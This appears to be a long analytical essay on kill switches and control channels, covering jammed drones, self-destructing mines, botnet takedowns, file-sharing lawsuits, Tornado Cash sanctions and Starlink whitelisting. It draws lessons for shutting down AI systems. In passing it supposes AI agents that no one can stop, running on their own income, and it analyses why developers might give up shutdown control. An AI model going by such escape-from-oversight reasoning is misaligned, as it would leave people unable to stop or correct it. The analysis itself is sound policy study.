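American policy defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023). A drone that follows a truck its pilot picked out does not meet this definition, because it steers toward the target but does not select it. A fiber-optic drone does not meet the definition either.

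Most of the Ukrainian evidence concerns autonomous steering. CSIS found that people still made the decisions to attack, and the pilot likewise selects the target for NORDA's software. CSIS says operators can override the autonomous functions, but a pilot whose link is jammed cannot. At 100 km an hour, a drone that locks on from a kilometer away takes 36 seconds to reach its target. If a civilian walks into view during that time, the pilot may be unable to call off the attack.

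Long-range drones, by contrast, can fly for hours without contact with an operator, following routes of more than 1,000 waypoints. To reach targets deep inside Russia, they must cross a belt of jamming 60 km wide. Yet the Lyutyi, a drone reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian refineries, still relied mainly on manual control for its final approach when CSIS studied it. Analysts also choose its targets in advance, and the operator receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages.

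The Hornet, an American-designed drone in Ukrainian service, does more of the target selection itself. It finds possible targets and its operator approves them, according to Euromaidan Press. The operator needs a working link when approving a target, but not for the whole attack. How much this approval restrains the drone depends on what operators can see and how often they refuse.

There is less evidence of machines choosing targets alone, though some of it now concerns existing weapons. Russian forces struck Kyiv on December 2, 2026, with drones that use autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Kryzhanivska adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but this does not establish that a machine chose what to hit in Kyiv. Activists at arms talks in Geneva that November said that drones able to strike independently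 had been used in a few cases but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a Ukrainian report whose title means "Without GPS and constant contact", found in September that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

Manufacturers intend to make drones more autonomous. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose guidance modules are already in use at the front, has a five-step plan for drones that take off, attack and return in complete radio silence after a pilot marks a point on a map. Jamming makes each step more attractive, but so far it has affected how drones reach their targets far more than who chooses those targets.

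### Rules for a drone that has lost its link

The U.S. Department of Defense addresses this problem in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually known as Directive 3000.09, which took effect on January 25, 2023, and replaced a 2012 version. The directive lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure in the weapons it covers, as Human Rights Watch notes. It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defense publication.

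The 2012 text from the Department of Defense barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft from selecting and attacking new targets when communications failed or deteriorated. They could attack only targets that an authorized human operator had already selected. The 2023 version appears to keep this requirement. The rule allows last-mile guidance, since a drone that loses its link may finish an attack on a truck that its pilot has chosen, but it may not look for another truck if the first one drives away.

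The requirement applies only to semi-autonomous weapons. Weapons that the Pentagon approves as fully autonomous are meant to select targets without a link. The article in War on the Rocks argues that such weapons are becoming critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. An expected enemy is therefore already influencing what the American military wants to buy. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means, which makes it harder to say where the link-loss rule stops applying.

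Corbett proposes a more cautious default for reconnaissance. Before launch, commanders would give each drone a short list of tasks to carry out if it lost contact. In his example, the drone visits the assigned areas, looks for listed types of equipment and determines where they are. It then flies back toward its operator until the link returns, and reports. The drone searches alone but does not fire. An artillery unit may attack what it finds, so its mistakes can still kill people, but somebody has a chance to catch them first. This default would suit a drone meant to return much better than one that destroys itself on impact, because the enemy could easily defend against attack drones that turned back whenever they were jammed.

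Neither the American directive nor Corbett's proposal binds Russia or Ukraine. A treaty might, but the latest attempt to start negotiating one failed. It was made under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed agreement ratified by 128 countries, which make decisions by consensus. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted those negotiations to begin in 2026. Instead, the conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and no commitment to make it binding.

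According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a majority had backed talks on a legally binding protocol. At about 2 a.m. on the last day, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by 3:30 a.m. Løvold, who writes for a group that campaigns for legal rules, also blames the United States for weakening the wording over several days. Either country can veto a binding rule when the talks resume.

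The same convention already has a rule for weapons that nobody can contact. Its Amended Protocol II, from 1996, requires anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than 10% may fail to do so. Each mine must also have a backup that permanently disables it, for example by letting an essential battery run down. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

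Of 1,000 such mines, at most 100 may remain after a month and at most one after four months. If the first mechanism leaves 100, the backup has to work on at least 99 of them. Engineers can test this before anyone lays a mine, and the army using the mines does not have to keep a communication channel open or send an order.

An enemy cannot block this shutdown by jamming or trigger it with a forged signal, because the mine does not use a signal to shut down. The rule avoids the dilemma drone crews face by giving up control over timing. If civilians move into a minefield on the second day, nobody can use the mechanism to switch the mines off early. Armies presumably accept this more readily because their own soldiers may have to cross the same ground later.

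An automatic expiry works best when the harm a machine can do before the deadline is tolerable. An FPV drone already has a similar limit, because its battery soon runs out and it usually destroys itself in the attack. A machine that can recharge has no such limit unless its designers build one in.

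## Malware, botnets and police takedowns

A botnet is a set of infected computers that one operator controls through a command link. Police can disrupt the botnet by cutting that link or by sending their own commands over it.

Police and security companies have attacked botnets this way since at least 2008. Botnet operators are criminals, so the outsiders trying to break in usually have the law on their side. But the operators' incentives resemble those of a drone crew under jamming, and they can change their software in days and answer to no regulator. If hostile pressure reliably produced systems that nobody can stop, malware should be among the first examples.

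### WannaCry's accidental stop

On Friday, May 12, 2017, WannaCry spread around the world, locking files and demanding a ransom. It hit British hospitals and a Spanish telecom company, according to Motherboard. WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without commands from an operator. Several hours later, a British security researcher known as MalwareTech registered a web address that the worm tried to contact, and the worm largely stopped spreading. The researcher told Agence France-Presse that the discovery was accidental, Rappler reported.

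WannaCry's creators probably never meant to build a kill switch. SecurityWeek explains the check for a web address as a way of detecting researchers' test environments, where the program would quit. Once the address existed, every newly attacked computer looked like a test environment, so the program quit there too. This did not help machines that were already infected. IBTimes UK's *Chinese hackers try to take control of WannaCry ransomware kill switch* cites expert estimates of between 100,000 and 200,000 affected systems. Costin Raiu, a researcher at the security company Kaspersky Lab, thought the hackers trying to take over the kill switch might only have wanted fame. If they had succeeded, they could presumably have restarted the worm.

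Altered versions of WannaCry appeared within days, and iTnews' *New WannaCrypt variants emerge* reported five. Some differed from the original only in the address. In *WannaCry*, Suiche describes registering one of the new addresses, which stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading the infection. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that another was registered on May 15, when it was receiving about one connection a second.

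Versions of WannaCry without a kill switch were much less successful. One sample that Raiu shared was corrupt and could not infect anything, according to iTnews. Motherboard reported that the worm had returned without a kill switch, then corrected the story after Raiu realized that the samples without the switch had not spread in the same way. In the one contrary report, the security company Cyphort said it had found a version without a switch in four countries, according to IBTimes UK's *WannaCry 2.0?*. But Infosecurity Magazine judged in *#WannaCry Roars Back After Killing the Kill Switch* that WannaCry's direct descendants had failed to match its impact. It quoted an expert who thought that somebody had patched the original program and that its creators had not produced a new one.

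People tried to remove the kill switch almost immediately, but they mostly failed. Two of the three conditions for selection were present, since versions differed and the researchers' action stopped only those that checked an address somebody had registered. The third condition, reproduction, was missing because a version that cannot infect a computer leaves no descendants. It was also a poor test because researchers were urging everyone to update their systems, so any later version would have found fewer vulnerable machines than the original did. WannaCry shows how quickly people will try to remove a kill switch once an outsider has used it, but it is little evidence of whether a working version without one would have taken over.

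It is also odd that some of the people altering the worm put in a new address instead of trying to do without one. This gave researchers the same opening again, which they used within hours or days.

### Police on the operator's own link

WannaCry's check carried no commands, so its developers lost nothing by giving it up, whereas a botnet's operator relies on the command link to make money.

Researchers first noticed Emotet in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. It grew into a rental business in which other criminals paid to install their own programs, including ransomware, on the computers it had infected, according to WeLiveSecurity (2021). Ukrainian authorities put the total damage at $2.5 billion. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its servers, as Eurojust announced in *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).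 Arete's *Good Europol Hunting* (2021) describes their plan to use Emotet's own update link to send an update from the seized servers to every infected machine that still contacted them. The update removed the malware in April.

This was the Stryker attack with the roles reversed, since the police had taken over the criminals' genuine controls.

Emotet returned in November 2021. Police had cleaned the infected computers, and officers in Ukraine had raided a suspected operator's home, but people who knew how to infect more computers were still free. The botnet was then active on and off. A later headline listed beside ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* refers to a "latest resurgence" after three months of silence.

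In August 2023 the FBI used the same approach on Qakbot. It identified more than 700,000 infected computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. The FBI redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers and used them to instruct infected machines to download an uninstaller. Krebs on Security (2023) described the removal of the malware from tens of thousands of machines. Courthouse News reports that Qakbot's administrators had received about $58 million in fees from ransoms over the previous year and a half.

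The FBI acted under a search warrant, and its uninstaller was designed only to cut the computer off from the botnet. Those limits matter because a link that lets criminals install any software on a computer would let the police do the same.

### The takedowns of 2025 and 2026

International operations have since become larger and more frequent. Many are part of Operation Endgame, which began in 2024 and targets the programs that ransomware gangs use to get into company networks.

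In May 2025, police took down much of the infrastructure of Lumma, a program that steals passwords and other data. Trend Micro, a security company that tracks Lumma, found that the number of accounts it targeted dipped slightly that month and returned to its usual level during June and July. A leak of the identities of Lumma's alleged core members later that year did more damage. Lumma's activity fell markedly, and many of its customers moved to the rival programs Vidar and StealC, but Trend Micro saw activity rise again from the week of October 20.

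DanaBot, which Operation Endgame also dismantled in May 2025, took longer to recover. Researchers detected a new version in November, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025). Also in November, authorities took down the infrastructure behind Rhadamanthys, another data stealer, along with a remote-access tool and a botnet. Eurojust said that infrastructure was responsible for hundreds of thousands of infections.

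*'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that police later targeted StealC, which had picked up some of Lumma's customers. In June 2026 they struck it together with two other malware services, SocGholish and Amadey, and recovered 27 million stolen logins. Less than five months later, police had to act against StealC again. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) describes an operation by nine countries against StealC, CastleRAT and Gootloader, which Europol announced on November 12. Police seized 257 web domains and 235 servers, 102 of which belonged to StealC.

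The most unusual case is Sality, a botnet that had run since 2003. Police and the security company CrowdStrike dismantled it on August 31, 2026. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) attributes its long life to the lack of a central server that police could seize. It also reports more than 11 million infected devices, but *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives 11 million as the number of internet addresses linked to the botnet. One computer can use many addresses over the years, so the botnet's peak of up to a million machines at once is a better measure of its size. CrowdStrike says the operator can no longer control the infected machines. Officials have not named the operator, who could presumably build another botnet.

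### Measuring what takedowns achieve

A security company that tracks one family of malware can tell whether it returns after a takedown. It is harder to establish whether the takedown reduced crime, because the malware's customers can switch to other suppliers. Landesman (2010), in *Are takedowns an exercise in futility?*, found that several takedowns early that year had little or no effect on the volume of spam.

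Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, examined 12 botnet takedowns using 127 billion spam messages that arrived at a decoy domain between 2005 and 2014. For each of 260 internet providers, they divided the number of addresses sending spam by the number of customers. They then predicted each week's ratio from the previous week's and from factors such as national income, and added a term β for the week of each takedown and for each of the six weeks after it. The cumulative effect of a takedown is

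e^(β₀ + β₁ + … + β₆) − 1.

Six takedowns reduced spam in the first week.

| Takedown | Method | Change in first week | Cumulative change after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rustock, 2011 | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Bredolab, 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Coreflood, 2011 | Cutting the link | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| McColo, 2008 | Cutting the link | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Grum, 2012 | Cutting the link | −11.3% | +49.4% |
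| Virut, 2013 | Cutting the link | −21.7% | +113.8% |

Of the takedowns that reduced spam at first, only Rustock and Bredolab still showed a reduction after six weeks, and both involved physically seizing equipment. Waledac showed no significant change at first and a 3.5% reduction by the end. Investigators took over Mariposa's control servers without seizing them, the criminals regained control, and spam increased.

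The contrast between seizing equipment and cutting a link is suggestive, but it rests on two seizures. The large percentage increases may also be misleading, because total spam had fallen so far by 2013 that a modest number of newly infected machines could produce them. Several takedowns came so close together that the model could not separate their effects, and the figures for Bredolab, Coreflood and Grum each include the effect of an earlier takedown. All the data came from a single decoy, which may have attracted only the less sophisticated gangs.

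Spam did eventually decline, though Edwards and colleagues think that other measures were probably the main reason. Email providers got better at filtering. Researchers also discovered that a handful of banks processed most of the payments for products advertised in spam. Visa tightened its rules for merchants soon afterward, and spam then dropped significantly. Restricting payments targeted the income that made the command link worth having, rather than the link itself.

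In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) followed three malware operations from October 2015 to September 2016, using download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software. The authorities moved against all three in the first three months of that period. Dridex, which steals banking details, grew while the police operation against it was under way and faded only months later. Dorkbot's network activity dropped sharply but briefly. Downloads of Upatre, which mainly installed the Dyre malware, fell steeply after the people behind Dyre were arrested in Moscow. Three cases are too few to show that arrests work best, but the result is consistent with what happened when somebody exposed Lumma's alleged members.

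The most detailed study, *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), covers a related business. "Booters" are websites that rent out the capacity to knock other sites offline with floods of traffic, sometimes from botnets. In December 2022 police seized the domains of 48 of the largest. The study found that 23 of the booters never returned. The other 25 did, half of them within 19 hours, but their new sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones.

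Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% for at most six weeks. That range summarizes four datasets that do not agree well. The booters' own published counts fell by about 18%, from 55 million to 45 million attacks a week, while one network of decoy machines recorded a fall of half. Attacks often dip around Christmas, so the police may not have caused all of the drop. Customers then seem to have moved to new suppliers, mostly small ones. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of all booter-reported attacks, survived throughout.

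Police struck again in May 2023, seizing 11 booters, nine of which they had seized before. All 11 came back, and the number of attacks hardly changed. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators. If so, takedowns select for persistent operators, but the sites that survived were no harder to seize in the second round.

### Keeping the link and shutting others out

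Botnet operators keep using their command links even though they have good reason to fear them. Emotet's operators rented out access to infected machines, and Gootloader's sold it to ransomware gangs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). They would have no access to sell if they could no longer send orders to those machines. Even Sality, which could keep infecting machines without its operator's help, was still under that operator's control after 23 years.

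The earlier calculation of when removing a channel is worthwhile assumed that a task is worth V to the operator with or without the channel. A botnet's operator gets V through the channel, so removing it would reduce V to zero and would not be worthwhile however often the police interfered. The operator can quit, rebuild, or try to keep the channel while shutting everyone else out, and operators have responded to takedowns in all three ways.

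Operators can shut police out simply by choosing in which country to host their servers or register their domains. SecurityWeek reported that, after the 2025 takedown, Lumma's developer said police could not seize the main server because it was somewhere they had no access. Among seized booter domains, the share registered in the United States fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second, but the second wave included only 13 domains, so the drop may be chance.

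A criminal business can go only so far to evade the police, because its customers are strangers who have to be able to find it, and police can pose as customers or follow the same advertisements. Booters that moved to new addresses lost most of their visitors. Rebuilding is also cheap, and an operator who can be back in business within a day has little need to design a system that police cannot reach. This may be why officers were still finding hundreds of ordinary servers to seize in November 2026, 18 years after the McColo takedown.

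Takedown records are a biased sample, however, because police can seize only what they can reach. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Europol's view that decentralized botnets are particularly resilient. Sality's long survival supports this, but one example can't establish how many others are still running. Malware that receives no remote commands would rarely appear in these records, because it would have no command link for police to seize.

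Police can get into a botnet because its operator needs to send it commands. WannaCry spread without commands, so whoever altered it could try to remove its kill switch without giving anything up. File-sharing networks can also run without a central operator, and so might AI agents that no one can stop, if they could earn enough to keep running without instructions.

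## File sharing, Tornado Cash and software no one controls

A botnet's operator needs the command link because the income comes through it. American copyright law gave the companies that followed Napster into music sharing a good reason to look for a way to earn money from users they could not police, and they found one in advertising. Courts, unlike jammers, publish their reasons, so designers could read which features had got their predecessors into trouble.

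### Napster's index

Napster, which appeared in June 1999, let people copy songs from each other's hard drives, but they depended on the company to find them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, described the process in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001). When a user logged in, Napster's program sent the names of the user's music files to the company's servers, which added them to a searchable index. When someone searched the index for a song, the server returned the internet address of a user who had it. The song was then copied directly between the two computers.

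The index let Napster see which songs its users were offering and shut out anyone who broke the law.

Record companies sued Napster in December 1999, and the Ninth Circuit agreed that they would probably win on two grounds. The first was contributory infringement, which means knowingly helping others infringe. The recording industry's trade association had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files, and the songs were still available. The second was vicarious infringement, which makes a company liable for its users' infringement if it has the right and ability to supervise them and profits directly from the infringement. Napster's website reserved the right to close any account for any reason. The company had also told the trial judge that it had improved its methods of blocking users, which the judge took as close to an admission that it could police its service. The Ninth Circuit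 held that a company with this power escapes vicarious liability only by using it "to its fullest extent".

Under the same decision, an operator with no specific information about infringement is not liable merely because its system allows copying. A designer who read both passages could see that a company would be in a stronger position if it had no index to search and no accounts to close, and so really could not see or stop its users. Pretending not to know would not be enough. One of Napster's founders had written about the need to stay ignorant of users' real names because they were "exchanging pirated music", and the trial judge treated the document as evidence that Napster knew about the infringement.

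### Successors without a center

In *When Code Isn't Law*, the law professor Tim Wu (2003) compares the programmer to a tax lawyer, who looks for gaps between a law's goals and its limits. People who dislike a law can lobby to change it, but that takes organization. They can also act in ways that make the law hard to enforce against them, which scattered programmers and music fans can do without organizing. Wu argues that copyright was unusually vulnerable to this because copyright owners had long enforced it against the few businesses able to distribute copies on a large scale. If a file-sharing network had no such business, they were left to sue its millions of individual users.

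Napster left the songs on its users' computers and kept only the index, unlike MP3.com, which offered songs from its own computers and lost in court in 2000. Gnutella, released in March 2000, dispersed the index too. Each computer passed search requests to its neighbors, and no company ran the network. Wu calls the design an intentional effort to avoid a lawsuit, and by 2003 nobody had sued Gnutella's developers for their work on it. One of them, Gene Kan, wrote that the recording industry was teaching programmers about the legal consequences of their inventions, and that Gnutella now looked like a much better idea than Napster.

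Gnutella came out in 2000, and two programmers wrote FastTrack, the most successful of the next networks, late that year. The Ninth Circuit did not rule until 2001, so the designers were reacting to the lawsuit against a competitor, before any appeals court had settled the law.

Operating without a central server caused problems for Gnutella. It crashed in late July 2000, when thousands of Napster users tried to switch to it after a judge ruled against Napster, and it stayed unusable for more than a month. Researchers at Xerox found that almost 70% of Gnutella users shared no files, and no one could make them. FastTrack brought back some hierarchy by giving well-connected computers more of the work and using a central server to register users and help them find each other. In the summer of 2002, FastTrack had two to four million people online at a time, while Gnutella averaged about 160,000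 computers.

Wu counts about 58 file-sharing programs from 1999 to 2002, of which only four or five had lasting significance. FastTrack was the biggest network, even though Gnutella carried the least legal risk. FastTrack's designers had given up the controls that led to Napster's shutdown but kept others that made the service work. Some of the companies using FastTrack also moved abroad to stay out of legal reach, as botnet operators do. KaZaA's parent company incorporated in Vanuatu, and Grokster kept its servers on the Caribbean island of Nevis.

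In April 2003 a federal judge in California ruled in favor of Grokster and StreamCast, which distributed file-sharing software. The judge observed that if either company closed and switched off every computer it controlled, its users could go on sharing files "with little or no interruption". This lack of a kill switch counted in the companies' favor.

Wu doubted that the trick would work in many other areas of law. Copyright depended heavily on gatekeepers, and few people felt bad about breaking it. In a survey from 2000, 78% of people who downloaded music did not consider it stealing. Peer-to-peer networks also had engineering advantages, such as saving the cost of a central server, so avoiding liability was only part of their appeal.

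### Liability for intent

In June 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the companies' victory, as Goldman recounts in *Grokster Supreme Court Ruling*. In its opinion, available on the website of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the Court accepted that neither company knew when its users copied particular files. But it held that anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement.

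Liability now depended on the companies' intent, and the evidence was embarrassing. StreamCast had planned to capture Napster's users if a court shut Napster down. Its chief technology officer said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", for the publicity. Both companies earned their money from advertising, so more copying meant more income, and neither tried to filter out copyrighted files. StreamCast turned down another company's offer to help monitor infringement and blocked the internet addresses of organizations it suspected of monitoring its networks.

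After the decision, a lack of control was no longer a complete defense, but developers still had some legal incentive to give up control. The Court treated the missing filters as supporting evidence of unlawful intent, but said in a footnote that a failure to filter would not create liability without other evidence of intent. Knowing that customers infringe is not enough either. A developer who built the same network but did not advertise it for infringement or write incriminating emails would have been much safer than Grokster. Two days after the decision, Chander and Sunder (2005) argued in *Apple Rips While Grokster Burns* that the ruling substantially reduced the legal risks for technology companies.

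The justices did not settle whether such a developer would be liable. Three thought the companies might be liable even without inducement, because there was so little evidence of lawful uses, while three others thought the lawful uses were sufficient.

The Court returned to the subject in March 2026 in a case about Cox, an internet provider that did have the power to disconnect customers who shared music illegally. Record companies had won a $1 billion verdict because Cox kept serving accounts that they had repeatedly reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the verdict did not stand because contributory infringement now requires more than continuing to serve known infringers. The company must have induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

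After this decision, a provider has less reason to avoid having a switch, but also less reason to use one. Since 1998, a "safe harbor" in American law has protected online services from copyright claims if they meet certain conditions, including having a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Justice Sotomayor warned in a separate opinion that providers with no realistic prospect of liability have little reason to meet those conditions.

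Vicarious infringement, which applied to Napster because it could close accounts, also remains a ground for liability. A lower court rejected this claim against Cox because the company charged a flat monthly fee and so did not profit directly from the copying. The ability to supervise users is still a legal risk for a service whose income rises with infringement.

### How Tornado Cash gave up control

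Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, records every payment in a public ledger, so anyone who can connect an address to a person can follow that person's money. Tornado Cash hides where the money goes, using a method that the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, described in *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), a suit against the US Treasury. Users pay a fixed amount into a shared pool and receive a kind of password, which lets them later withdraw the same amount to a different address. An onlooker can see the deposits and withdrawals but, if enough people use the pool, cannot match them. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on the network itself, operate the pool without human involvement.

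Tornado Cash's developers, including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, put the software on Ethereum in 2019. At first they could change the pools, but they gave up that power in 2020 in what they called a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 users. At least 20 contracts, including the pools, became permanently unchangeable. Nobody, including the developers, can now remove them or turn a customer away.

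People could still change other parts of the project, including its website and a register of middlemen who, for a fee, make withdrawals harder to trace. For most of the payments these middlemen handle, part of the fee goes to people who have locked a token called TORN into the system. Tornado Cash could therefore keep producing income after its pools were beyond anyone's control, a combination that no botnet operator has managed.

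Fear of the law is a less clear motive for Tornado Cash's design than for Gnutella's. The Fifth Circuit calls privacy and immutability the service's two "prized attributes". People who put money into a pool have good reason to want assurance that its developers cannot rewrite the rules and take it, so customer demand alone might explain the design.

### Sanctions on a program

The Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list on August 8, 2022. The listing covered the website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, at least 20 of which no one could change. The Treasury's main concern was North Korea, whose hackers had stolen almost $1 billion in cryptocurrency to help pay for nuclear and missile programs. Services like Tornado Cash, known as mixers, handled more than 65% of North Korea's illicit cryptocurrency in 2021, up from 21% in 2019.

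Six users sued, lost before the trial judge and appealed. According to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024), they based their case on the unchangeable contracts alone. They won in November 2024. The law allows the president to block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest, and the judges held that the contracts were not property because, as BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains, nobody could control them or exclude others from using them. The court called the Treasury's worries about money laundering "undeniably legitimate" and suggested that Congress might update the law, which dates from the Carter administration.

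The ruling may protect few other projects. BCLP points out that many of them keep some control over their services, and that the court's reasoning would not seem to cover those. This gives projects that want the same protection a stronger reason to give up whatever control they have left.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. Sanctions could deter law-abiding Americans from using the pools, which would make the remaining users easier to trace, but they could not keep North Korea out.

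### The developers in court

Prosecutors can charge whoever runs an ordinary mixer. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated Bitcoin Fog. Nobody operated Tornado Cash's pools, so the cases against its developers depended on what they had built and what they still ran.

In May 2024, a Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed. The judges held Tornado Cash's developers responsible for how the software worked because the developers had designed it that way, with nothing to hinder criminals. Under this reasoning, giving up control of the software does not excuse its developers and may even be part of the offense.

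In August 2025 an American jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Prosecutors were free to try those two charges again. Storm asked the judge to throw out the conviction, and the request was still pending at the end of 2025. The jurors evidently accepted that running a business around software no one controls can be a crime, but they did not agree that the developer had joined in the laundering.

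### Donors, dissidents and thieves

The people who sued the Treasury had lawful reasons to hide their payments. Tyler Almeida used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort, fearing that Russian hackers would otherwise trace the gift. Kevin Vitale began using it after learning that someone had linked his cryptocurrency dealings to a physical address. According to a figure cited by the Fifth Circuit, nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to laundering. The true share is probably higher, since successful laundering is hard to detect, but many users were presumably honest.

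Tor, a network that hides which websites a person visits, has a longer record of serving people under censorship. It grew out of work at the US Naval Research Laboratory, and volunteers around the world run the computers that carry its traffic. When Russia began blocking Tor in December 2021, the nonprofit that maintains the software counted more than 300,000 daily users there. It asked volunteers to run more unlisted entry points so that Russians could still connect. The Russian government could order internet providers in the country to block the network, but it could not get a list of users from a head office because none existed.

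American investigators faced the same obstacle with Silk Road, a drug market that ran through Tor. They had to find its operator themselves, and arrested him in October 2013.

Supporters of such tools argue that a dictatorship can demand to use any power to refuse criminals. If Tornado Cash's developers could still block North Korean hackers, someone might also force them to block people like Almeida. Critics reply that removing this power leaves victims of theft with nobody to turn to, and that democratic courts lose their power along with the censors. The disagreement is partly about whether anyone can build a control that only legitimate authorities can use. Authentication helps little because it can establish who sent an order but not whether the sender should be obeyed, and two governments may each send a genuine order.

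### How the law changes the incentive

In the earlier calculation, keeping an oversight channel pays when s·e·H > f·V, that is, when the harm it averts exceeds the value lost to forged stops. Legal rules add another consideration. Let K be the liability per task that the owner expects after keeping control, and R the liability after giving it up, leaving aside the harm already counted in H. Keeping control then pays when

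s·e·H − f·V > K − R.

When stops were forged in 1% of tasks and the operator bore all the harm, the left side was 3. If keeping control adds more than 3 per task to the operator's expected liability, the operator does better without control, even though the channel averts more harm than it causes.

| Legal rule | Example | Effect on K − R |
|---|---|---|
| Those who can police users are liable if they fail to | Napster | Raises it |
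| Authorities can sanction only what somebody controls | Tornado Cash's contracts | Raises it |
| Those who promote misuse are liable, with or without control | Grokster | Little change |
| Those who police users are immune | The 1998 safe harbor | Lowers it, if there is liability to avoid |
| Those who release a service without safeguards are liable | Pertsev's conviction | Lowers it |

Some AI bills would exempt models that anyone can download and run, so their shutdown requirements would bind only developers who still control their systems. A shutdown law written that way has the same effect as the Napster rule.

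Penalties for giving up control reverse the incentive most directly, but they threaten the makers of tools like Tor as well as those of mixers, unless the law distinguishes the two by something other than their design. They also deter only developers whom the authorities can identify and reach. Most importantly, they have to be in place before developers give up control. The Treasury acted about two years after the ceremony that made the pools permanent, when the developers could no longer switch them off, whatever the punishment.

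## Equipment and chips that their maker can disable

Makers of physical equipment tend to keep some control over what they sell, whereas Tornado Cash's developers gave up control of their software before the authorities acted against it. A company that sells a bus, a tractor or a satellite terminal can often still update it, diagnose its faults or refuse it service after the sale. Customers mostly welcome this, but it becomes a problem when they and the company, or their governments, come into conflict.

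### Starlink in Russian hands

SpaceX, the American company that runs Starlink, has never officially sold the service in Russia, but Russian troops in occupied Ukraine got terminals. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), reports emerged in 2024 that terminals had come in through third countries under the names of front men. Soldiers used them for internet access and to relay drone video. By the end of 2025 they were mounting terminals on drones, which could then hit targets up to 80 km behind the lines. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that Russian developers were doing this on a large scale by January 2026, endangering Ukraine's supply routes.

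SpaceX could not just turn off Starlink over the front, because Ukrainian forces used it too (The Washington Times, 2026), so it needed a way to tell the two sides' terminals apart. B2B News' *Russian forces lose Starlink access* (2026) reports that Fedorov, then Ukraine's defense minister, asked SpaceX to act. The Ukrainian government approved a whitelist of verified terminals, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026), and SpaceX stopped serving the rest. A foreign company thus enforced a government's decision about who was entitled to the service.

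Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on February 1 that the steps against unauthorized Russian use seemed to have worked, TechSpot reports. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, says SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals on February 5, so the company probably acted in stages.

Under a whitelist, legitimate users bear the consequences of mistakes. Ukrainian civilians and soldiers had to register their terminals or lose service, and a unit that missed the deadline could have lost its connection in the middle of a battle. This does not seem to have happened often. Serhiy Beskrestnov, the defense ministry adviser responsible for the matter, said the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time.

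The effect on the Russian side was immediate. *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* (Naber, 2026) describes a radio message, intercepted by a Ukrainian reconnaissance unit, in which a Russian soldier said that all they had left was "radios, cables and pigeons". A source on Ukraine's General Staff told Interfax-Ukraine that Russian attacks had become less frequent in some areas. Ukraine had an interest in spreading such accounts, but The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* also reports complaints from Russian military bloggers, which are harder to dismiss.

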